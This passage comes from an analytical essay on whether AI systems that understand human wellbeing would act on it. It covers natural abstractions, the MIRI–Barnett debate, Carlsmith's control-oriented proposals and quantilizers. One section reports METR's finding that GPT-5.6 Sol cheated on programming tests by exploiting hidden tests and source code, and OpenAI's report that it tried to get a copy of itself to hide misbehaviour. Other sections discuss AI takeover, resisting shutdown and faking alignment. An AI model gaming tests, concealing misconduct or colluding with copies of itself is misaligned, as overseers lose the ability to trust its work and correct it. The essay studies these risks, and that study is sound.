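*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the US wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

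| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a classifier at telling them apart | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy on the emails alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian celebrity | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose sushi as their favourite food | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

The email result is the most interesting because the emails contained no festivals or foods that would reveal the writer's culture. On emails written with suggestions, the classifier did barely better than the 55 percent it would have scored by always answering "Indian". The changes in food and celebrities involve too few people to mean much.

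The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards the Americans' natural style more than they moved Americans' writing towards the Indians', though both effects were small. They also made people within each country write more alike, so part of the change is that writing became more similar in general. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the Indians' larger shift, because grammatical errors fell by about the same amount in both groups.

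In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, someone writing about Diwali without AI suggestions mentions worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another writer, who uses the suggestions, mentions lamps, fireworks and new clothes, and describes a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Nothing in the second description is wrong, and both writers may celebrate in the same way.

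### From describing a culture to running one

None of these models controlled anybody's life, and a clichéd story about a wedding doesn't change how real weddings are held. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest of the three story studies, by Bhatt and colleagues, used mostly small ones. Their results don't show that a powerful system would reduce cultures to display.

Bhatt and colleagues' classifier shows how easily a measure of culture could go wrong. It recognized nationalities almost perfectly from a limited set of words. If a planner used something similar to check whether a town was still recognizably Bengali, it could keep the names, sweets and festival dates and change everything else without lowering the score. The planner would also need power over the town and a reason to change it. That reason could be as ordinary as protecting the score, since fixed performances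 are safer than letting people alter their own customs in ways the classifier may not recognize.

In the historical cases, governments suppressed people on purpose, so those cases don't show that a system would drift into this by accident. But it could also happen without suppression or a planner. Suppose that young parents who live far from their own parents ask a chatbot how to celebrate Diwali, and it suggests lights, sweets and time with family. Over a generation or two, the prayers to Lakshmi could disappear from many homes. Because the parents would have chosen every change themselves, the loss would be very hard to tell apart from ordinary change in a tradition.

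## Whether a capable learner would understand what matters

Many of the failures described so far start with a mistake, as when a recognizer identifies a picture as a person, or a classifier treats sweets and festival dates as a culture. A much more capable system might not make such mistakes. It would have been trained on an enormous amount of writing about friendship, grief and religion, and might reason about them better than most people do.

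Whether that would be enough depends on what "understanding" means. Take the would-be doctor, who is now content at home. An AI system might have any of these abilities:

- **Predicting what people say.** The system knows that she will rate her life 8 out of 10 and tell visitors she is happy.
- **Predicting what people would endorse after reflection.** The system knows what she would think of her life after a year of talking to women who became doctors elsewhere, and to women who could have and chose not to.
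- **Judging correctly in conditions nobody has met.** Someone invents a harmless pill that removes unwanted ambitions, and the system knows whether such a pill would have been good for her.

Suppose a hundred women in her position all say they are content, and thirty of them would think differently after the year of conversations. A system can predict all hundred answers and still be wrong about the considered opinions of thirty women. More survey data won't help, because the system already predicts the surveys perfectly. Fear and politeness also affect what people say, so a system built only to predict answers has to reproduce their effects.

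Predicting the result of reflection is harder, partly because there may not be a single result. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that one person could plausibly end up with different values depending on somewhat arbitrary details of how they reflected. For example, the would-be doctor may come to resent her life only if she happens to meet the happiest doctors before the exhausted ones. A system that arranges the meetings can predict her conclusion accurately because the order it sets partly determines that conclusion.

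Grace draws the hopeful conclusion that if a person's considered values cover a range instead of a single point, a system with slightly wrong values might still match what some version of that person would value after reflection.

Conversation can't settle the question about the pill, because nobody has taken it. Trying it wouldn't settle the question either, because everyone who took it would be content, and people disagree about whether that contentment is worth having.

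### Concepts that different minds might share

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the most developed case that a capable learner would understand what matters. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different minds, learning about the same world, will converge on roughly the same concepts. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why with the example of a tree. The exact position of each molecule in the tree makes almost no predictable difference to anything on the far side of a field, because noise in the air wipes out the signal. A few facts about the tree do matter at a distance, and the concept "tree" summarizes them. Any system predicting with limited computing power has a reason to use such a summary. Some neural networks trained only to predict have developed a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees.

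Wentworth gives another reason in an interview on episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A brute-force search through every possible way of sorting one-megabyte pictures into apples and everything else would take something like 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore have a good idea of which groupings are worth naming before they hear the word. Yudkowsky used a similar count against Hibbard to show how many rules fit the same labelled smiles. Wentworth argues that the count leaves out whatever lets babies ignore nearly all such rules, and that a neural network may ignore many of the same ones.

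Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result about when one mind's concepts must translate into another's. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, but each uses their own hidden variables to explain how the parts are related. Alice can guarantee that her variable is recoverable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers meets two conditions:

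1. **Mediation.** Once you know the variable, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
2. **Redundancy.** Either part is enough, without the other, to work out the variable.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, you can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks. Once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one chunk from the motion of molecules in the other. Bob's variable has to account for everything the chunks have in common, so it must contain the temperature, even if he has no concept of temperature.

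The proof in the other direction relies on Bob being free to choose a clumsy variable, such as the complete state of the first chunk. Alice can recover her variable from that only if the first chunk determines it. Bob could equally have chosen the second chunk, so her guarantee requires that each chunk determine her variable. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, which matters because few real concepts would meet them exactly.

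The theorem is less useful for wellbeing than for temperature. Suppose Alice and Bob observe what the woman with simulated friends says and does. Her contentment might roughly meet both conditions, since it shows in both her words and her behaviour and explains why they match. But neither her words nor her behaviour reveals whether her friends are real, so nothing guarantees that Bob's explanation will include real friendship. If Bob also inspects the computers that run the simulation, he will learn that her friends aren't real, but the theorem won't help him decide how much that matters. Wentworth and Lorell also note that a variable meeting both conditions doesn't always exist.

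In 2020 Wentworth gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He has since clarified that he meant the things people care about, and has raised his estimate for those to at least 85 percent. He is less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they can differ widely between distant cultures. So a system could share our concepts of a friend, a home and a prayer and still disagree with us about what to give up for them.

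Another problem with learning values from people's feedback is that any data on what people want is only a proxy for what they want, and a good enough learner may predict the data best by modelling how people produce it. Wentworth hoped the data would be good enough to point the learner towards values, but too noisy for it to work out how people rate things. He admitted that no data might meet both conditions, and gave this approach a 10 to 20 percent chance of success even if the network already represents human values in a simple way. More data and a better learner would improve the predictions, but could also let the learner work out how people rate things.

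Philosophers can disagree about wellbeing without the concept being confused. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that a word with no natural abstraction behind it would constantly confuse people when they used it with each other, because nobody would have quite the same concept. People once called whales fish, but this didn't cause that kind of confusion. A whale is near the edge of both the cluster of fish-like things and the cluster of mammals. Once biologists could read genes, they had good reasons to class whales as mammals for most purposes, though "fish" is still the more useful comparison for body shape.

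People can usually talk about how their friends are doing without confusion, and theories of wellbeing disagree about unusual cases such as simulated friends. So wellbeing may be a sound category whose borderline cases are disputed. But a planner that searches widely will find those cases, and we have made no discovery like the genetic code that settles how to treat them.

### The argument from faces

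In a simpler argument, Grace compares leaving boredom out of a system's values, as in Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated moment, to leaving the nose out of a face. Children drawing a face from memory forget the nose, and adults writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A neural network trained on thousands of photographs doesn't make that kind of mistake. She reproduces eight portraits from a website of computer-generated faces, without picking the best ones, and they all have noses. She recalls once seeing a face made of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures very rare.

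Grace thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI systems have learned faces might carry them out better than she does. She also says she can't describe a set of values that is close enough to human values that training would produce it, yet would be disastrous if a powerful AI acted on it.

This is good evidence against one route to disaster, in which the developers write down what matters and leave something out. It is weaker evidence that a model would learn about goods people seldom mention. A model can learn that faces have noses because almost every photograph of a face includes one, but seldom-mentioned goods would appear less often in its training data.

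Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, was unimpressed and said he would take notice when the image that a system scores as most face-like looks human. A search for the highest face score tends to produce something no human would recognize as a person, much as Christian and colleagues' search of a reward model produced gibberish. A planner told to find the best possible life would run the same kind of search.

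Defenders of Grace's argument replied that nobody makes portraits by searching for the most face-like image possible. A generator produces a sample by turning random numbers into a picture that resembles its training photographs. One commenter added that setting a typical generator's random inputs to zero, their single most probable value, still produces an ordinary face. An AI system could perhaps plan similarly, by generating realistic futures and steering towards those that people would like.

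People usually want more from a planner than a typical result. Someone who asks for an excellent essay needs a system that can tell excellent essays from ones that merely look excellent. Steering a generator towards high scores gives up some quality to stay close to familiar examples, which works for portraits because people want a familiar-looking face. One of Soares's defenders predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces, then steered by a face detector, would produce something nightmarish. A future without disease or poverty would also be unfamiliar, so a planner may have to work in situations where it has few training examples to be worth building.

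Suppose one outcome in a million is strange and worthless but scores higher than all the others. A generator that samples at random will produce it about once in a million attempts, while an optimizer that compares all million outcomes will choose it every time. Soares's objection therefore applies to systems that maximize a learned score, and the reply shows only that developers don't have to build such systems.

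Ronny Fernandez, who found Grace's arguments about values the strongest part of her essay, later raised a different problem. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a human face, but they are much worse at judging whether a future is good. Some awful futures would look wonderful to the people labelling them, and a network trained on those labels would learn to rate them wonderful too.

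Errors in the labels affect samplers and maximizers alike. They are especially relevant when the signs of flourishing survive but what matters is lost, because nobody would notice the loss. Grace's comparison would be more reassuring if the people labelling the photographs had often mistaken noseless faces for normal ones and the network had learned to draw noses anyway.

Fernandez still thought the comparison should make people more optimistic. Ege Erdil, who discussed the essay with him, argued that rare errors are harmless in a portrait generator but could be catastrophic in a system that makes irreversible decisions. Fernandez answered that he would be fairly happy with one bad result in a million, because he had been expecting about 70 percent of superintelligent systems to aim for a worthless world.

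### What existing tests measure

Language models have mostly done well on several kinds of tests of moral knowledge, including GPT-4.5 on everyday norms. But those tests mostly measure whether a system can predict what people say.

The Delphi experiment, which Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, was an early attempt to teach a language model to make moral judgments. The researchers trained it on a huge collection of ordinary people's verdicts on everyday situations, then tested it on new ones. Its verdicts often changed correctly when a detail changed. For example, it approved of helping a friend but not of helping a friend spread fake news. It also learned some of people's prejudices. When the researchers put a version online in 2021, users found that they could sometimes get it to approve of appalling acts by adding that these would make people happy.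 Delphi is old by the standards of the field, and current models would rarely make this mistake, but it is still a useful example of a system with good everyday judgment that a mention of happiness could mislead.

Comparisons with experts have a different weakness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate advice on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. That is impressive, but the study measured how good the advice seemed to readers, and nobody followed it and reported back. Advice can please people without helping them, as with the chatbot that keeps reassuring someone about a romance.

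In the closest test of wellbeing itself, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of about 64,000 people in 64 countries and compared the models' estimates of each person's life satisfaction with the person's own survey answer. The models picked up broad patterns, such as healthier and richer people being more satisfied, but made larger errors in countries that are under-represented in the models' training data. A planner that relied on such estimates would misjudge people in those countries more.

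Better data would probably reduce those errors, and newer models may already make fewer. But the study graded the models against what people said, so a model with a perfect score would correctly give the would-be doctor an 8.

### Setting the signs against the substance

In most lives, the measurable signs of flourishing agree with what matters, so a system that looks only at the signs can easily do well on tests. Suppose the two agree in 950 of a test's 1,000 cases. A model that goes entirely by the signs gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong. A model that considers both, and is right 90% of the time whether or not they agree, gets a lower score of 900.

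| Cases | Model that goes by the signs | Model that considers both |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| The 950 where signs and substance agree | 100% | 90% |
| The 50 where they conflict | 0% | 90% |

A developer who looked only at the overall score would choose the wrong model. A decisive test would consist mostly of cases where the measurable signs conflict with how well people are actually living, including both good signs in bad lives and weak signs in good ones. In one case, the residents of a care home smile at visitors because staff punish anyone who complains. In another, a gruff man never smiles and rates his life a 6, as everyone in his town does, but he loves his work and his daughters and would change very little. The second case is needed because a system could pass the first just by distrusting smiles.

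A fair test would need carefully chosen cases. Every theory of wellbeing discussed earlier finds something wrong in the care home, so researchers can mark a system's answer without first settling what makes a life good. The theories disagree about simulated friends, so there researchers could check only whether the system knows how the theories differ. The cases would also need to be new. Language models have read a lot about experience machines and *Brave New World*, and may give the expected answer because they recognize the story. A better test would place the evidence, such as a rota showing that residents lose their garden visits the day after they complain, among pages of ordinary detail.

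If an optimizer will use a wellbeing model's scores, researchers also need to test those scores, including on outcomes the optimizer has found. A chatbot might write a thoughtful paragraph about the care home while the wellbeing model that scores its plans still gives the smiling residents the highest score.

To test whether a system can predict the results of reflection, researchers could ask people about some part of their lives, give them relevant facts and a few months to think, and ask again. The system would pass if it predicted the later answers from the earlier ones. In the meantime, people would have to choose what they read and whom they spend time with, or the researchers would influence the result.

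Nobody can grade a model's answers about conditions that no one has experienced. The nearest substitute is to hide a real kind of loss from the model. Developers could remove everything about solitary confinement from its training text, then describe a prison where everyone is safe, warm and well fed but kept apart. If the model foresaw what isolation does to people, it would have recognized a harm that nobody had described to it. The test would be expensive because it requires training a model from scratch, and writing about loneliness in general would still provide hints, but it would be much better evidence than another survey.

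### Extending human concepts to new situations

Carlsmith, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, has argued that judging unfamiliar conditions is largely a matter of philosophy. Philosophers take a concept that people apply confidently in familiar cases, such as knowledge or right action, and ask how it applies in strange ones. They revise both their general principles and their intuitions about particular cases until the two fit together. Carlsmith points out that this resembles out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning, where a system has to handle inputs unlike any in its training data.

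He suspects that some of these questions have no objectively correct answer. Two people might share the same everyday morality and extend it differently to medical experiments on pigs, without either making an error of fact or logic. They could still care a great deal about which extension an AI system adopts. This is why he describes the philosophy he wants AI systems to do as "human-like" rather than simply "correct". Teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching physics.

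If he's right, the natural abstraction hypothesis is less helpful where it is most needed. Very different minds might all discover temperature without agreeing on how "friendship" extends to simulated people. Moral evidence is also harder to get than scientific evidence. People can observe moral opinion changing over time, but no experiment shows whether the new consensus is better than the old one.

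Carlsmith's main example of a very high-stakes case is manipulation. Existing ideas about manipulation developed among people of roughly equal abilities. A far more capable system might know a hundred true and relevant things to tell the would-be doctor, and might be able to predict which selection would leave her content and which would leave her furious. It has to choose what to tell her, and a rule against lying doesn't determine that choice. People may also be unable to check the choice if they can't follow the system's reasons.

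Carlsmith doesn't conclude that an AI system needs exactly human concepts. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it counts, and a concept only has to withstand as much optimization as the system applies to it. Most philosophical mistakes are survivable, and people presumably make them all the time. He adds that borderline cases often matter less because they are borderline. For example, someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive.

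That is less reassuring in the case of simulated friends. They may be a borderline case of friendship, but they could make up a person's whole social life, and a system that wrongly counted them as real friends might provide them to everyone.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of human-like philosophy, since they will be better than people at nearly everything. He worries more about whether they will use that ability when they act. A system could know exactly how people would extend the idea of friendship after as much reflection as they liked and still choose its plans by a different standard.

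## Whether understanding would govern what the system does

A tobacco executive may know more about lung disease than most of his customers. The knowledge helps him predict lawsuits and word his advertisements, but it doesn't make him want people to live longer. An AI system might likewise understand very well what makes lives good and use that understanding only to predict how people will react.

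In the sense used here, a system knows about a value if it can predict which outcomes people would find good in that respect, and it cares about the value if those predictions determine which outcomes it brings about. Neither requires the system to feel anything. The simplest models of decision-making represent knowing and caring separately. For each plan *a*, a planner estimates the probability *P*(*o* | *a*) of every outcome *o*, multiplies it by a score *U*(*o*), and adds up the results. It then carries out the plan with the highest total. Learning about the world improves *P* but doesn't change *U*.

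Suppose a planner of this kind runs a care home and correctly predicts the effects of two plans.

| Plan | Average survey answer | Residents' own verdict after a year's reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Reward cheerful answers with outings | 9.1 | 3 |
| Hire more night staff | 8.0 | 8 |

If *U* is the average survey answer, the planner chooses the outings. It has the last column right, and may even use it to work out which residents will need the most coaxing. Understanding the residents better would only make it better at raising their answers.

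### Bensinger's genie and the artificial sweetener

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized a popular argument that AI will be safe without special effort. According to that argument, a system too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and a system that understands the instruction will follow it. Hibbard relies on much the same idea when he claims that the smiley-face scenario contradicts itself.

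Bensinger replied that this overlooks a system that understands human values but isn't motivated by them. Programmers have to give the system a goal at the start, when they understand human values poorly. The system may later understand those values completely, but its original goal still determines how it uses that understanding. In a reply quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Bensinger argues that programmers can't avoid this problem by telling the system to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to grasp them. Somebody has to write that instruction in code too, he says, and there is "no ghost in the machine" to work out what they meant.

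Yudkowsky and Soares use human beings as their example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarizes their point as saying that it is hard to predict, from how evolution works, that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Our ancestors who liked sweet food tended to get more energy and leave more descendants, so natural selection favoured a taste for sweetness. A biologist can know all this and still put sucralose in her coffee because she likes sweet things, even though it gives her almost no energy.

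Soares used this analogy when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope. If the drives that training strengthens relate to the developers' aims the way a sweet tooth relates to having descendants, the system could understand those aims perfectly and still choose the equivalent of sucralose.

The biologist shows that understanding what shaped your desires needn't change them, but not how often training will miss its target. There are reasons to think training is more likely to hit its target than natural selection was. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), points out that evolution could not have aimed human desires at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early in training, so those concepts could at least shape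 their motives. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which Barnett co-wrote, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy where they need a theory that data could refute. That seems a fair criticism of the probability they assign to disaster, but one analogy is enough to refute the claim that understanding a goal guarantees caring about it.

### Barnett's argument

MIRI's older stories often feature instructions that go wrong through being incomplete. In one of Yudkowsky's, you wish for your mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional portrayals of AI go. Barnett thinks GPT-4 should have changed how people regard such stories. His argument goes roughly like this:

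1. MIRI's researchers used to say that it would be hard to specify a function that scores outcomes about as an ordinary person would.
2. GPT-4 can tell people which outcomes are good and which are bad, about as reliably as an ordinary person.
3. So developers have, or will soon have, something close to such a function.
4. So one part of the problem is easier than those researchers expected, and they should be somewhat more optimistic than they were.

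Barnett's point is that people can use GPT-4's judgments about human values. A system could understand what people value and still lie about it or keep quiet, but GPT-4 answers when asked, and a developer can feed its answers into another program. Barnett doesn't accuse MIRI of believing that AI systems would never understand human values, nor does he claim that GPT-4 cares about them or that the rest of the problem is easy.

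The tests of social norms support the second premise fairly well for everyday situations. Barnett sets the standard at ordinary human judgment because Yudkowsky's story about the burning building seems to require only the judgments you would make yourself. But people using ordinary judgment approve of a care home whose residents smile when nobody mentions the punishments.

### What the replies leave in dispute

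Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligent system would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said he had always been writing about the system's preferences, and that getting something into those is a different task from getting it into its predictions. He argued that because human values are complicated, there is more to get into the preferences and more that can go wrong. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, though they were never the obstacle to building one.

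Barnett could accept most of this and still say that the target has become simpler. One commenter illustrated his position with a short program that calls GPT and asks what's good, so that the system has to care only about the answer. Someone replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is an equally short program, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Another commenter objected that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning. Bensinger asked how, concretely, good language understanding would help people control a superintelligent system. He didn't think MIRI had ever regarded a usable function of this kind as an important part of the problem.

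Soares doubted that GPT-4's judgments come in a form anyone could safely give to a superintelligent optimizer. When Barnett pressed him for a prediction, he proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with indirect proposals, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially, but it is one of the few checkable predictions in the exchange.

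One commenter defending MIRI argued that preferences are harder to instil than beliefs because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A system with a wrong idea about chemistry will make bad predictions in many areas, and training will correct it, but a system can be an excellent chemist without caring about human welfare. A sceptic replied that developers control the rewards and can penalize bad conduct as heavily as bad chemistry. The response was that conduct doesn't reveal the motive. A system that wants to calculate digits of pi, and expects to get further by pleasing its developers for now, would earn the same rewards as one that shares their aims.

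Some people reject the idea that language models merely predict what humans prefer. One commenter asked what evidence about the inside of GPT-4 could support it. Vojta Kovarik, who sides with MIRI, thinks current models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem is getting powerful systems to care robustly. By this he means that they would have no competing aims, would extend their values correctly to new cases, and would keep those values under much stronger optimization.

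Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that today's models are easy to make helpful and honest because they learn mostly by imitating people. He expects future systems to rely on reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for results, and to treat humans as something to manipulate. A character in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a staged debate, takes the hopeful view that today's models are "a statistical mirror of human common sense". If Byrnes is right, that description could be accurate and still be little help in predicting how future systems will behave.

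Barnett has the stronger argument about ordinary requests. A language model asked how to get your mother out of a burning building won't suggest that she leave through a tenth-floor window. But his argument doesn't show that the model's judgments would stay reliable once a powerful system searched for outcomes that those judgments rate highly, and MIRI worries mostly about that search.

### A model that cheated on its tests

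A year after his post, Barnett restated the point more simply, saying that language models usually carry out instructions the way the user meant them. But a more recent model sometimes failed to do this on long programming tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

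METR was trying to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

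So a developer who trusted the raw score would have credited the model with a horizon at least 24 times as long as the one it gets when only doing the task as intended counts as success. This is a real case in which a score failed to measure what people wanted, even though the system can explain very well what a programming test is for.

But the size of the gap is a poor measure of how often the model cheated. Once METR discards the cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, so the estimate depends heavily on a few results. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It was also testing capability rather than alignment, and it notes that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats. A model may not always realize that a shortcut breaks the rules.

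Another part of METR's post gives better evidence about awareness. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment makes little sense unless the system somehow represents that people would object. However, METR had to rely on OpenAI for those incidents, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

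METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, and says it could worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in a test is itself only a sign of good motives. Misleading signs are also easier to notice in programming, where someone can read the code and see that it doesn't solve the problem, than in a town that seems contented, where there may be nothing comparable to inspect.

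### Asking for flourishing itself

If survey answers are the wrong target and a capable system understands flourishing, the obvious proposal is to tell it to act on that understanding. Then nobody has to list every good, and the target improves as the system learns more. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a related but more ambitious idea, in which a system works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Barnett regards it as an aspiration for an ideal world rather than the minimum needed for survival.

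Suppose a town wants to help its lonely old people and instructs a system to do whatever, on its best understanding, would make their lives good. The system could give them a voice companion that phones every evening and always has time to listen. Or it could organize a minibus so that they can visit each other, with the cancelled trips and quarrels that this would involve. A proxy can get back in at several points:

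1. **The instruction.** The system has read about flourishing as pleasure, as what people say they want, and as what they would endorse after reflection. "Your best understanding" doesn't choose between these. A language model will interpret the phrase far more sensibly than the code Bensinger had in mind, but sensible people disagree about simulated company.
2. **The evaluator.** Writing the instruction doesn't ensure that the system acts on it. To train it to do so, the developers have a wellbeing model rate records of the calls and trips, and training strengthens whatever raises those ratings. The evaluator might say, if asked, that a phone companion is no substitute for friends, and still give a warm conversation 9 out of 10.
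3. **The feedback behind the evaluator.** The evaluator learned from people who compared pairs of records. They saw a pleasant phone call next to a minibus trip on which two women argued about a window, and most of them preferred the call. An evaluator that reproduces their choices perfectly will also reproduce the mistake, if it is one.

Even a perfect evaluator wouldn't rule out the sweetener problem. A system that earned its rewards through warm conversations might come to seek them, even with people who would be better off taking the minibus.

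These problems don't make the proposal worse than maximizing survey answers. An evaluator trained on a wide range of writing about loneliness will catch many errors that a survey can't, and a small remaining error may do little harm if the system doesn't search hard for ways to exploit it. But training still needs a score for each action, and that score is a proxy even if the target is called "flourishing".

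### Safe systems with alien motives

In his essay, Carlsmith asks whether the system needs to care about the right things at all. He reads the main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a version of the fragility of value argument, in which training gives a superintelligent system strange drives and the system takes over the world to satisfy them.

He thinks the drives may well be strange. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile when a system optimizes hard for long-term outcomes. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and have no long-term goals of their own. These systems should avoid "rogue behavior", which includes resisting shutdown and taking over the world.

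The motives that matter most for this purpose apply to actions rather than to the distant future. If a bookkeeper never steals because she has a superstition about other people's money, her employer's money is as safe as it would be with an honest bookkeeper, provided the superstition holds whenever she has a chance to steal. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make on specially altered pictures but can still be reliable enough for practical use.

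Carlsmith breaks an AI system's decision to go rogue into four parts: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden routes, how much it fears a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power that success would bring. Strange long-term goals increase the desire for power. Strong aversion to the forbidden routes could still outweigh that desire, even in a system whose values nobody would want to see optimized.

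This plan depends on systems declining forbidden routes to their goals, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by taking some forbidden routes to finish programming exercises. Carlsmith observed in 2025 that misbehaving models mostly pursued goals people could recognize, such as finishing the task. Sol's cheating seems to fit that pattern, so it isn't much evidence of alien goals. The stakes were also low, and a system that cheats on a test might still refuse to seize power.

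The most serious objection, which Carlsmith acknowledges, is that a system with any long-term goals may find a way to pursue them that its scruples don't rule out. If it won't lie, it can mislead by selecting true statements, and if developers block that, it can look for another way. This repeats Bostrom's succession of amendments, with aversions in place of rules. Developers could keep long-term goals out of the system, but customers will want systems that run companies and research programmes for years, and it's unclear how much of that work a system could do without something that functions as a long-term goal.

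Carlsmith also concedes that his argument offers no extra reassurance about systems that fake good motives during training. Strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation, just as the bookkeeper's employer can't tell which sums the superstition covers. Some of those situations may allow no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares think attempts to build obedient systems with imperfect values will fail too. Carlsmith is more hopeful, but he calls relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives "extremely dangerous" and would want people to stop as soon as they could.

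Suppose it works, and the town gets a system that does what the council asks and never resists correction. The council can replace the voice companion with the minibus whenever it likes, but it will do so only if somebody notices that the residents have stopped seeing each other. The residents enjoy their calls and have not complained.

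## Proposed safeguards and their limits

A safeguard has to block at least one of the steps that lead a town to settle for pleasant phone calls. A system that optimizes less hard is less likely to find plans that score well but do no good. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask before it acts. Richer measures leave out less of what matters. People who are free to refuse or complain may also bring up a loss that nobody thought to measure.

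### Picking a good plan instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a way of optimizing less aggressively that comes with a mathematical guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the idea. The quantilizer starts with ordinary plans, such as those a human manager might choose, weighted by how likely the manager is to choose them. It ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

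Suppose some kind of plan makes up a fraction *p* of ordinary plans. Even if every plan of that kind is in the top fraction *q*, those plans make up only *p*/*q* of the plans there. The quantilizer therefore chooses one of them with probability at most *p*/*q*.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the plans a care home manager could choose involves secretly punishing residents who complain, and that these plans produce the best survey answers.

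| How the system chooses | Chance that it punishes complaints |
|---|---|
| Imitates managers (*q* = 1) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.0001 | Certain |
| Maximizer | Certain |

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes quantilization as a way of moving between imitating people and optimizing a proxy, and the table runs from imitation to optimization. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among ordinary plans, so the expected hidden harm is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary amount, or ten times when *q* = 0.1. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what is wrong with a plan.

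A commenter in the discussion *explained simply quantilizers* considers Taylor's optimality theorem the important part. If all you know is that ordinary plans do limited harm on average, no other method scores better with the same worst-case guarantee. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes no answer more than ten times as common, whereas the usual penalty on KL divergence can let a very rare answer become thousands of times more common, as long as it stays rare.

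Satisficing is an older idea, in which a system takes the first plan that clears some threshold. Replacing a sliding bonus with a pass mark is similar. A commenter on the forum post *when to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Good teachers who care about learning can clear a pass mark without drilling pupils for the test, although bad teachers still have a reason to drill. The usual objection to satisficing in AI is that the system could build a maximizer, since doing so would clear almost any threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this because ordinary plans rarely involve handing decisions to a maximizer.

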